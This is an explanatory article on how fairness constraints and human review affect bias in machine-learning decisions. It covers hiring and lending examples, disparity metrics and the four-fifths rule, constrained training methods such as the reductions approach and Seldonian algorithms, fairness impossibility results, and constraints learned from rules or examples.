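# Human ethical constraints in machine learning, and whether keeping a human in the loop reduces bias

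## What human-in-the-loop, ethical constraint and bias mean

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from recorded examples. Employers, banks, courts and welfare offices use the resulting models to score and sort people, and some of these models have put people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex or nationality. People try to prevent this in two ways. They can impose an ethical constraint, which is a requirement the system must satisfy while it optimizes its objective. Or they can put a human in the loop, which means a person takes part in each decision and can change it before it takes effect. Researchers disagree about whether human review reduces discriminatory bias, partly because they use the same words for different measurements.

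Suppose an employer uses a trained model to shortlist applicants for a set of similar posts. One hundred women and one hundred men apply. The model scores every applicant, the top scorers go on a shortlist, and a hiring manager may or may not look at the list before the invitations go out.

### How the model learns, and how discrimination gets in

The employer starts with records of past applicants. Each record holds some features (education, previous jobs, the text of the CV) and a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether the firm hired the person or how a supervisor later rated them. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model scores new applicants, and the employer picks a cut-off.

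Discrimination can enter a model through its training labels. If past managers preferred men to equally able women, the label "hired" partly reflects that preference, and a model that predicts the label well will reproduce it even if no one intends it to.

A model can still discriminate by sex after the applicant's sex is deleted from the data, because other features act as proxies, which means they correlate with the protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law or common morality condemns discrimination). Where more women than men have worked part-time, a model that rewards an unbroken full-time record will rank women lower on average, even if the data has no field for sex. Amazon once had software that reviewed job applications and marked down CVs containing the word "women".

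Missing data are harder to see. The employer knows only how the people it hired turned out, so the model can't learn from the data that earlier managers rejected some good candidates. If few women applied in the past, the model also has fewer examples of strong female candidates' CVs to learn from.

The label a system learns from can be very different from the outcome an employer cares about. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a recommender that predicts how well a CV matches a job advertisement at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex trained the recommender on candidates' positive or negative replies to jobs that its recruiters suggested to them. It does not learn whether companies hire the candidates its recruiters contact. In the records that Kaya and Bogers analysed, from April 2023 to July 2025, about 71% of contacted candidates never replied,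 and candidates whom no recruiter contacted had no chance to reply.

### Two places to intervene

People can act before deployment by constraining what the model learns. The employer might require that the model shortlist women and men at similar rates, or that it overlook good candidates equally often in both groups. The requirement is usually written as a mathematical condition, and the training procedure searches for the most accurate model that meets it. The constraint applies to every applicant in the same way, but someone has to decide in advance which inequality matters and how much of it to tolerate.

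A human can also be in the loop at the moment of decision. A reviewer, here the hiring manager, sees the model's recommendation and makes or approves the final choice. A choice that differs from the recommendation is called an override. The reviewer may know things the model does not, such as that an odd gap in a CV was military service, but the freedom to override also lets reviewers act on their own preferences.

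The two interventions can undo each other. Suppose the employer constrains the model so that it shortlists 36 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men, and the manager then removes six women and no men. The final shortlist of 30 women and 40 men violates the constraint, even though the model's output met it.

How much a person can do at the moment of decision depends on the arrangement. Kaya and Bogers take over a distinction between three of them from earlier work by Methnani and colleagues:

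- With a human in the loop, a person influences every decision. The manager reads each recommendation and decides whom to invite.
- With a human on the loop, a person supervises and steps in only when needed. An HR officer might look at weekly statistics and suspend the model if the numbers look wrong, while individual invitations go out unread.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone. The model sends the invitations and the rejections.

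(In machine learning the phrase "human in the loop" has another use, for people who help to train a model by labelling examples. Here it always refers to decisions.)

These labels cover quite different arrangements. A manager who sees only the 70 shortlisted names can remove people but cannot add back anyone from the 130 whom the model left out. Jobindex recruiters have much more freedom, because they can search a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves, whether or not they check the recommended candidates. Both arrangements count as having a human in the loop, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on bias.

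### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whatever its cause. Say the model shortlists 30 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, and there are two common ways to compare them. The difference is 10 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio divides one rate by the other:

P(shortlisted | woman) / P(shortlisted | man) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

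A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and other federal agencies adopted in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. The shortlist's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold.

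The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines call the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and describe cases where it misleads. In one, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants. The ratio is again 0.75, but if one job had gone to a black applicant instead of a white one, the black selection rate would have been higher, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact from those figures alone. The shortlist of 30 women and 40 men is stronger evidence, since six places would have to go to women instead of men before women outnumbered men. It is still not conclusive, because if the model had the same underlying tendency to select women and men, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in seven. With 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very poor explanation.

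The ratio can also make a large gap look small. In another EEOC example, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94, which is well above four-fifths. Yet the ban rejects Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the rate of non-Hispanic white applicants, and the agencies would treat it as having an adverse impact. When most people pass, it makes sense to compare rejection rates as well.

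An error-rate difference compares how often the model is wrong about people in each group, for example the share of suited applicants it leaves off the shortlist. Selection rates don't take into account who was suited to the job, so two quite different models can both shortlist 30 women and 40 men, as these invented figures for two firms show.

| | Suited applicants (of 100) | Suited and shortlisted | Unsuited and shortlisted | Suited applicants missed |
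|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, women | 50 | 24 | 6 | 52% |
| Firm A, men | 50 | 34 | 6 | 32% |
| Firm B, women | 40 | 24 | 6 | 40% |
| Firm B, men | 60 | 36 | 4 | 40% |

At Firm A, the model misses suited women 20 percentage points more often than suited men. At Firm B, it misses both equally often and shortlists the same share of unsuited women and men (10%). The gap in selection at Firm B therefore reflects the different numbers of suited women and men who applied. Kaya and Bogers make a related adjustment when they compare selection rates by gender among qualified candidates only.

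All of this assumes that somebody knows who is suited. If "suited" means "rated highly by the same managers whose bias is in question", then equal error rates are weak evidence that Firm B is unbiased.

### Disparity and discrimination

Calling a disparity discrimination is a judgement about why it exists or whether anything justifies it. A disparity can arise without discrimination, as perhaps at Firm B. But a manager who rejects one woman because she is a woman has discriminated against her even if the overall rates are equal. The EEOC has likewise said that the rule does not tolerate "up to 20% discrimination", because unlawful discrimination may be present whatever the size of the difference.

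American employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. Much of the worry about learned models concerns disparate impact, because a model that picks up a proxy for a protected characteristic has no intent to prove. Under the 1978 guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, roughly by showing that it measures something the job requires, or can otherwise justify it under federal law.

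The legal standing of that approach is now in doubt. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate-impact liability, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department said that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The US Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from federal hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, and other agencies would still be free to interpret the guidelines as they wish. Several states have gone the other way. Allen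 and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* lists California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois among those that have recently written disparate-impact liability into their own law.

Researchers outside the United States also use the 80% threshold. Kaya and Bogers apply it to Danish data, but say they use it for illustration and make no claim about what is acceptable.

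The guidelines call for measuring adverse impact first on the whole selection process and then, usually only if the whole shows a problem, on its parts. For the employer here, the whole process is the model plus the manager. Measuring the model alone can mislead, because the manager's overrides may bias the results of a fair model or reduce the harm from a biased one.

### Three questions in one

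"Does human review reduce bias?" can mean three things, depending on what we compare the reviewed decisions with. Suppose the employer tries four arrangements on the same applicants, and each arrangement shortlists 40 of the 100 men. These figures are also invented.

| Arrangement | Women shortlisted (of 100) | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 24 | 0.60 |
| Model alone | 30 | 0.75 |
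| Manager reviewing the model | 28 | 0.70 |
| Better model, no reviewer | 36 | 0.90 |

Compared with using the algorithm alone, adding a human reviewer makes the disparity worse here, lowering the ratio from 0.75 to 0.70. This comparison matters to an employer whose model already runs unattended and who is considering adding a reviewer, and to lawmakers who require human review as a safeguard.

Compared with the person alone, the same combination of person and algorithm looks like an improvement, from 0.60 to 0.70. An employer needs this comparison if its managers have always read CVs unaided and it is thinking of buying a model to help them. But the improvement comes from the model, not from human review.

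A person working with an algorithm can also be compared with a better algorithm. The employer could have spent the money for reviewers on retraining the model under a constraint, and would have reached 0.90. American law has long included a similar comparison. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should look for alternative procedures that are about as valid and have less adverse impact. According to the Justice Department's summary, the 2026 opinion requires plaintiffs to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes.

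A study can answer one of these questions without answering the others. Kaya and Bogers compare recruiters searching alone, the recommender alone, and recruiters using the recommender, which covers the first two comparisons, but they do not compare the recruiters with an improved recommender. Judging whether a smaller disparity is an improvement also requires knowing how the quality of the decisions changed. A manager who drew the shortlist by lottery would bring the expected ratio to 1 but would pick worse candidates.

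### How reviewers respond to recommendations

Whether a reviewer moves the numbers, and in which direction, depends on when the reviewer follows the model. Researchers have names for three patterns.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. A manager with this habit approves the model's rejection of a woman whose CV plainly meets the requirements, so the review leaves the model's disparity mostly unchanged. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the higher-quality AI, apparently because they had stopped paying attention.

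Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. When a manager discounts the advice in this way, the final shortlist looks much like the one the manager would have drawn up unaided. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, cited by Kaya and Bogers, found that recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI. This difference in trust does not by itself show that the recruiters were wrong.

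Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and rejecting it when it does not. A manager who doubts that women suit the job accepts the model's low scores for women and overrides its high ones. The manager may still agree with the model most of the time, so the overall override rate can look normal. Detecting the pattern requires counting overrides separately for women and men, and for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

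## Ethical constraints written as mathematical conditions on learning

Most ethical constraints on training fit one general formula. Among the models h that stay within a limit, the training procedure looks for the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the average cost of its mistakes:

minimise E[loss(h)] subject to g(h) ≤ ε

The function g measures what people want to limit, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and ε is the most they will tolerate. Depending on the choice of g, the constraint can reduce the model's performance a lot or not at all.

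### A loan example

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default loses it 1 unit. Suppose also that the bank can tell exactly who would repay. It lends only to those 100 people and earns 100 units.

Now the bank caps the gap in approval rates at 10 percentage points.

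| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap (points) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Ten more loans in B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Ten fewer loans in A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Five more in B, five fewer in A | 55 | 45 | 10 | 90 |

Every way of closing the gap by one point means either lending to someone who will default or refusing someone who would have repaid. Each of these costs the bank 1, so 90 is the best it can do under the cap. (All three constrained policies also pass the four-fifths rule.)

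The two policies affect applicants very differently. One gives ten more loans in group B to people who will default, which may or may not help them. The other denies ten loans in group A to people who would have repaid, and nobody in group B gains anything. The constraint permits either policy. With real data, one will usually score slightly better on the training objective, and training will produce that one regardless of its effect on the applicants.

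If the bank had instead chosen a g that capped the gap in approval rates among people who would repay, the original policy would already comply, because it approves all of them in both groups.

### The multiplier as a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a charge. The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the loss, weighted by a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

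L(h, λ) = loss(h) + λ · (g(h) − ε)

In the loan example, closing the gap by one point costs the bank 1, so the multiplier that matches the cap is 1 per point. If the charge were lower, the bank would do better to pay it and keep the 20-point gap, and if it were higher, the bank would narrow the gap below the 10-point cap. The multiplier is therefore the cost to the bank of one more point of equality. With a cap of 25 points, the multiplier would be zero, because the 20-point gap would already meet the cap.

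With real data nobody knows the right price in advance. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, find it by trial. Their method reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes cost more than others:

1. Write the fairness definition as a set of linear inequalities. For demographic parity, which means equal approval rates, each group's rate may not exceed the overall rate by more than a small slack, or fall short of it by more than that. A 10-point cap between two groups of equal size means that each must stay within 5 points of the overall rate.
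2. Give every inequality its own multiplier, with an upper limit on their total.
3. Hold the multipliers fixed and train a model. The charges become costs on individual training examples, so that approving someone from the group with too many approvals costs extra and approving someone from the other group earns a discount. Any learning program that accepts such costs can do this step, and it needs no information about the fairness definition.
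4. Measure how far the new model breaks each inequality, and raise the multipliers on the broken ones relative to the rest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, averaging the models and the multipliers along the way. Stop when neither a different model nor different multipliers would improve on the average by more than a preset tolerance.

The output is a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained models at random for each applicant and uses its answer. The loan example shows why averaging is necessary. With a charge just below 1, the trained model approves the original 60 and 40. With a charge just above 1, every approval in group A loses money and every approval in group B makes money, even when the borrower defaults, so the model rejects all of group A and approves all of group B. Neither model meets the cap. If the bank uses the first model eleven times out of twelve and the second one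 time in twelve, it approves 55 and 45 people on average, exactly as the cap requires, and earns 90.

The drawback is that someone in group A who would repay has a one in twelve chance of being refused purely by random draw. For users who want a single fixed model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of multipliers and choosing the best result, which loses some accuracy or slightly violates the constraint.

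They tested the method on four data sets of about 8,000 to 60,000 people, predicting income, reoffending, bar exam success and whether someone has a prestigious occupation. On most data sets, their method and almost all its rivals removed much or all of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The exception was Dutch census data, where errors rose by the largest proportion. The method needs everyone's protected attribute during training, but not when it scores new people.

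Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, the learned model's error comes close to the lowest any model could reach under the constraint. More examples reduce how far the model might violate the constraint on new data, typically in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples from each group. A group with a hundredth as many examples as another therefore gets a guarantee about ten times looser, which is a problem when the constraint is meant to protect a small minority.

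### Seldonian algorithms

From that theorem a bank can learn how fast breaches shrink as data accumulate. It can't learn whether the model it has just trained will stay under 10 points. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a framework around that second question. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

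Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the model the algorithm returns after training on D, and g is positive when the model violates the constraint. For the bank, g would be the gap minus 10 points. The user also picks δ, the tolerated probability of a violation, such as 5%.

The user has to describe the unwanted behaviour, but doesn't need to know which models produce it. UMass' *AI Safety* page gives the example of a user typing that the false negative rates for men and women may differ by at most 0.1. The algorithm then splits the data in two. In candidate selection, it uses one part to find a model that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test. In the safety test, it uses the other part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the model; otherwise it returns "no solution found".

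The test needs fresh data because candidate selection favours models that look fair on the data it used, and some of them look fair by luck. It also needs a lot of data. If the bank's candidate model approves 55% of group A and 48% of group B in the held-out data, the 7-point gap is within the limit. But with only 100 people per group, the 95% upper bound on the true gap is about 19 points, so the model fails. It would pass with 2,000 people per group, because the bound would fall to about 9.6 points.

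(That calculation relies on a normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that takes such shortcuts "quasi-Seldonian", because its guarantee rests on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true.)

In their main fairness experiment, they used nine entrance exam scores to predict the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students in their first three semesters at university. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass, the difference between the two average errors was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm were required to keep this difference within 0.05 points with roughly 95% probability. Both succeeded, and neither ever returned "no solution found". The constraint still allows higher predictions for whichever sex gets better grades, as long as the average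 errors for men and women differ by no more than 0.05 points.

They then used data on the same students to predict whether a grade average would exceed 3.0, testing five definitions of fairness across 250 trials. Only their algorithms reliably enforced all five. Fairlearn, the software version of the reductions method, and another fairness method each violated at least one. The inventors ran this comparison themselves on a single data set, but it supports the concern that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new people.

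The insulin experiment tested medical safety rather than discrimination. People with type 1 diabetes use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal, and too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to compare two algorithms that adjust the calculator, across 200 trials. The standard algorithm's objective included a penalty for low blood sugar, but it still often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Its safety test blocks a change until there is strong enough evidence that the change is safe. With only a penalty, a harmful change can still be chosen because it brings gains elsewhere or because an unlucky sample makes it look safe.

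Later researchers have applied the design to other kinds of learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses candidate selection and the safety test in training on people's judgements of a model's output, a common way to tune chatbots. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the same kind of constraint to software agents that have to cooperate, where the undesirable behaviour might be collisions or disagreement. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a model it trains itself but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained. Many employers and banks buy their models. They could still run a safety test on a purchased model, but if it failed, they could not use candidate selection to produce a better one.

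### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee of this kind covers only the quantity in the formula. A bank that caps the gap in approval rates has no guarantee about the interest it charges each group. A guarantee about error rates does not correct for biased labels. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the data, although the safety test does not require knowing how that population is distributed. If the bank opens branches in another region, or a recession changes who applies and who defaults, the 95% figure no longer applies until someone tests the model again. The guarantee does not protect particular people either, since the average for women can be right while the model is badly wrong about one woman, or about older women as a group. It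 also covers only the model's output, so a reviewer can undo it afterwards.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

A user may want several kinds of fairness at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that some combinations are out of reach. They consider scores that estimate the probability of an outcome, here repayment, and set three conditions:

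- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70% repay.
- Balance for the positive class: people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group repays.

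A little algebra shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal its base rate:

b·y + (1 − b)·x = b, and therefore x = (1 − y) · b / (1 − b)

In group A, where 60% repay, the average score of defaulters, x, is 1.5 times (1 − y), where y is the average score of repayers. In group B, where 40% repay, x is two-thirds of (1 − y). Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that prediction is perfect. If repayers average 0.8 in both groups, defaulters must average 0.30 in group A and 0.13 in group B. Defaulters in group A then look like better risks than defaulters in group B, although both fail to repay.

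Two fairness conditions conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones (44.9% against 23.5%, as quoted in Hoze's *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*). Others replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, and some conflict between the two conditions is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this holds even if human decision-makers assign the scores instead of a program.

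How much the conflict matters in practice depends on how exactly the conditions must be met. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But Hoze cites 2023 work by Bell and colleagues, which found that the conflict matters less once practitioners accept small deviations. If the definitions contradict each other, a Seldonian algorithm returns "no solution found", and Agarwal and colleagues say that their guarantees become vacuous.

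### When a constraint hurts the people it should protect

Even a single, consistent constraint can do harm. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that constraints based on the popular definitions of fairness usually do, sometimes to the groups they are meant to help.

Their simplest case is screening for diabetes. A blood test has a small cost and early treatment a large benefit, so it makes sense to test everyone whose risk exceeds some threshold. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, the threshold is 2%. Using a recommended threshold of 1.5% and survey data on about 15,000 American adults, they find that 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans should be tested. Demographic parity would require testing the same share of each group. To test 75% of both, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for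 Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans whose risk is high enough to justify a test would then miss it, and some white Americans would have a test they don't need.

The problem is general because approval rates and error rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold. Two groups held to the same standard can have different rates because risk is spread differently within them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the best policy for each patient violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

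Hiding the protected attribute from the model causes similar problems. At the same age and body mass index, Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans. A model without race as an input therefore underestimates their risk, and a nominal risk threshold of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. In COMPAS data from Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65% of men with that score, so treating women and men with the same score alike holds women to a harsher standard.

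The most striking numbers come from a programme for patients with complex medical needs, with room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients. The model predicts who will have high medical costs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared two ways of filling the places:

| Rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol those most likely to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
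| Equalise false negative rates by race | 747 | 113 |

With the constraint, the model selects 45% fewer Black patients and also finds fewer high-cost patients. Black patients in these data were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained model missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them. Equalising the shares missed meant setting a higher threshold for Black patients.

The same constraint can also have the opposite effect. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs, and the constraint brought more of them into the programme. Whether the constraint does harm therefore depends on which group the unconstrained model serves worse, which a hospital can check before adopting it.

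Corbett-Davies and colleagues go further for settings with limited places and competing goals, such as a college that wants both strong students and a diverse class. They prove that several stricter definitions of fairness almost always lead to policies that some alternative beats on both goals. One of these definitions would, under mild conditions, require admission by lottery. The proof does not extend to demographic parity or equal false positive rates, which can sometimes produce one of the best available trade-offs. In the loan example, the cap allows the bank either to make ten more loans in group B or to make ten fewer in group A. If the bank cares about profit and about lending in group B, the first option is a defensible trade, but the second is wasteful because the unconstrained policy earns more and lends as much in group B.

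One objection to this comparison is that calling the single threshold "best" assumes that the risk estimates are right and that everyone accepts the costs and benefits behind them. Notes for a University of Toronto lecture make the same point, that the disagreement is about whether to accept that framework. These assumptions are fairly safe for a blood test but much less so for a hiring model whose labels record prejudiced managers' opinions. There, a parity constraint may correct for an error that the data can't reveal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that labels are often biased, but they would correct the labels instead. In the medical programme, Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more chronic conditions than white patients with the same predicted costs, probably because they had worse access to care. Predicting health instead of cost addresses that problem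 directly, while equalising errors about cost does not. This solution is weaker where no better label exists, as is often the case in hiring.

They also concede that someone might prefer a fair procedure on principle, or because it earns trust. In the 2018 version, Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

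Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, accept much of the criticism but want to redesign the constraints and keep using them. They object to "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off with no gain to anyone else. For example, a cancer-screening model could equalise its detection rates by missing more tumours in the group it now serves well. They propose minimum rates instead of equal ones, so that the model would have to find at least a certain share of cancers in every group.

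In the diabetes case, a minimum screening rate of 75% would leave Asian Americans at 81% and lower the threshold only for white Americans, so nobody at high risk would lose a test. In the loan example, a minimum approval rate of 50% rules out refusing ten people in group A but also obliges the bank to make ten loans that will default, so it still matters whether the guaranteed rate is worth having. Minimum rates help less where places are scarce, as in the medical programme, because every extra patient from one group displaces someone else. No formula can settle who should go first. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would ask people openly about such trade-offs, and they cite surveys that asked Americans how to balance competing goals when algorithms allocate government benefits.

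## Ethical constraints drawn from rules, examples and public judgement

A bank can write "approval rates may differ by at most 10 points" as a formula. It is much harder to write a formula for driving safely, choosing suitable films for a child or sharing out donated food fairly. For requirements like these, people have tried giving the system explicit rules, showing it examples of acceptable behaviour, asking those affected by its decisions, and writing principles in ordinary language. The result depends on whose judgement the system receives.

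### Rules combined with learning

Fox and Rey (2024), in *Representing Human Ethical Requirements in Hybrid Machine Learning Models*, studied a hybrid method, meaning one that learns from data but also accepts rules that people write. They used Algebraic Machine Learning (AML), which Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja introduced in a 2018 paper of that name. Instead of minimising a numerical loss, AML builds an algebra in which the rules and the training examples all hold as statements. Its building blocks are:

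- Constants, which are basic symbols such as "red light", "crossing", "fog" or the label "unsafe".
- Terms, which combine constants to describe one situation, such as a car crossing a junction on red in fog.
- Atoms, which are sets of constants that the algorithm creates during training. An atom is present in a situation if at least one of its constants is.

A situation counts as unsafe if every atom that contains "unsafe" is present in it. Suppose someone supplies the rule that crossing on red is unsafe. Two atoms can express it:

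atom 1 = {unsafe, red light}
atom 2 = {unsafe, crossing}

A car that crosses on red has both atoms, so it is unsafe. A car waiting at a red light lacks atom 2 and a car crossing on green lacks atom 1, so neither is unsafe. A training example might then show a car crossing into a closed road, labelled "unsafe". This example lacks atom 1, which contradicts the label. The algorithm therefore replaces atom 1 with a wider one, {unsafe, red light, closed road}. The new example fits, and the original rule still holds.

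Fox and Rey stress that the algorithm keeps checking the human rules as it creates new atoms, but this may not protect the final answer. Méndez, Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja (2026) explain in *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines* that a new situation usually lacks some atoms of every label, and AML can then choose the label with the fewest missing. They got better results by learning each atom's weight from the data. These weights don't have to follow the human rules, so the final classification could break a rule that holds in the algebra.

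With 50 to 2,000 training examples, the weighted version beat every standard method Méndez and colleagues tried on twelve image data sets taken together. On 29 tabular data sets, only XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, did clearly better. But the only rule the researchers supplied was the order of numbers, so their tests show that AML can learn, not how well it follows an ethical rule.

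Fox and Rey do not test that either. They describe how AML could represent two cases but report no accuracy for them. In one, the model predicts traffic violations from data such as locations, road works and weather. In the other, it analyses how people walk to help diagnose functional disorders, which impair the body in ways that medicine cannot fully explain. In the walking case, the only knowledge people supplied was that each of ten features is a number. The model did not include the ethical requirement that patients get the right diagnosis and care.

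Their more useful finding is that locally simple rules can add to a wider ethical problem. A red light means "stop" everywhere, and a speed limit is just as clear. But some delivery companies give self-employed drivers very little time and pay them less when they are late. The drivers speed, and only they are liable for the fines. A model that flags speeding could apply the rule correctly every time and still help enforce an arrangement the drivers consider unfair. Map data could update a speed limit in the model automatically, but if the law on drivers' employment changed, a person would have to define the new requirement.

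### Constraints learned from examples

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, want systems that are free to choose how to reach a goal, but only within ethical boundaries. These boundaries can come from rules or from examples. Examples help because people can often recognise acceptable behaviour without being able to state the rule behind it. In one rule-based design they describe, a program stores a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities in the same format and measures the distance between them. If the two are close enough, the program follows the preferences. Otherwise it moves down the person's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise. Someone has to decide how close the two must be and which compromises are acceptable.

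Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, used examples instead. Their program matches films with users and earns a reward based on the ratings. In a first phase, it proposes matches and a teacher tells it whether each is allowed. In the second phase the teacher is gone, and the program picks the option with the highest score:

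score = σ · (expected reward) + (1 − σ) · (expected approval by the teacher)

The designer sets σ between 0 and 1. These results cover 50,000 recommendations, made after the teacher gave 100,000 answers about randomly chosen matches. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible reward.

| σ (weight on reward) | Average regret | Forbidden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
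| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.193 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

A program given the explicit rules also made no forbidden recommendations, with a regret of 0.229. So at σ = 0.25 the examples worked as well as the rules. But this took 100,000 answers, more than any parent would give, and with 5,000 answers the same setting produced about 258 forbidden recommendations. The teacher was also unrealistically consistent, because the researchers generated its answers from their own table of which genres were off limits for which ages.

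They also tried the method on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They invented two patient characteristics and ruled that nobody with both should get the drug. The program could earn more reward only by breaking this constraint. At σ = 0.25, it still made about 1,500 errors in 20,000 decisions. Like the multiplier in a mathematical constraint, σ sets how the constraint is weighed against reward, so a large enough expected reward can override the teacher's objection.

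Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, kept the reward and the constraint in separate policies (a policy is a procedure for choosing moves). They used the video game Pac-Man, in which a player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Swallowing a capsule makes the ghosts edible for a while, and eating one earns 200 points. The constraint was not to eat ghosts, and the agent had to work this out from 100 games:

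1. An algorithm inferred from the games what the player seemed to value. It concluded that eating a ghost was about four times as bad as losing the game.
2. The researchers trained one policy on these inferred values and another on the game's own points.
3. A third component, the orchestrator, learned which policy should make the next move, given the distance to the nearest edible ghost. A parameter λ set how much the constraint counted against points.

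On its own, the points policy averaged 1,676 points. The constrained policy averaged 1,269 and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. At moderate values of λ, the agent played for points until it ate a capsule, switched to the constrained policy while ghosts were edible, and then switched back. An observer can see which policy chose each move, which is harder when a single score combines the two aims.

However, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly with λ. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when λ was above 0.22. Although the agent learned the constraint from examples, whether it complied depended on the designer's choice of λ.

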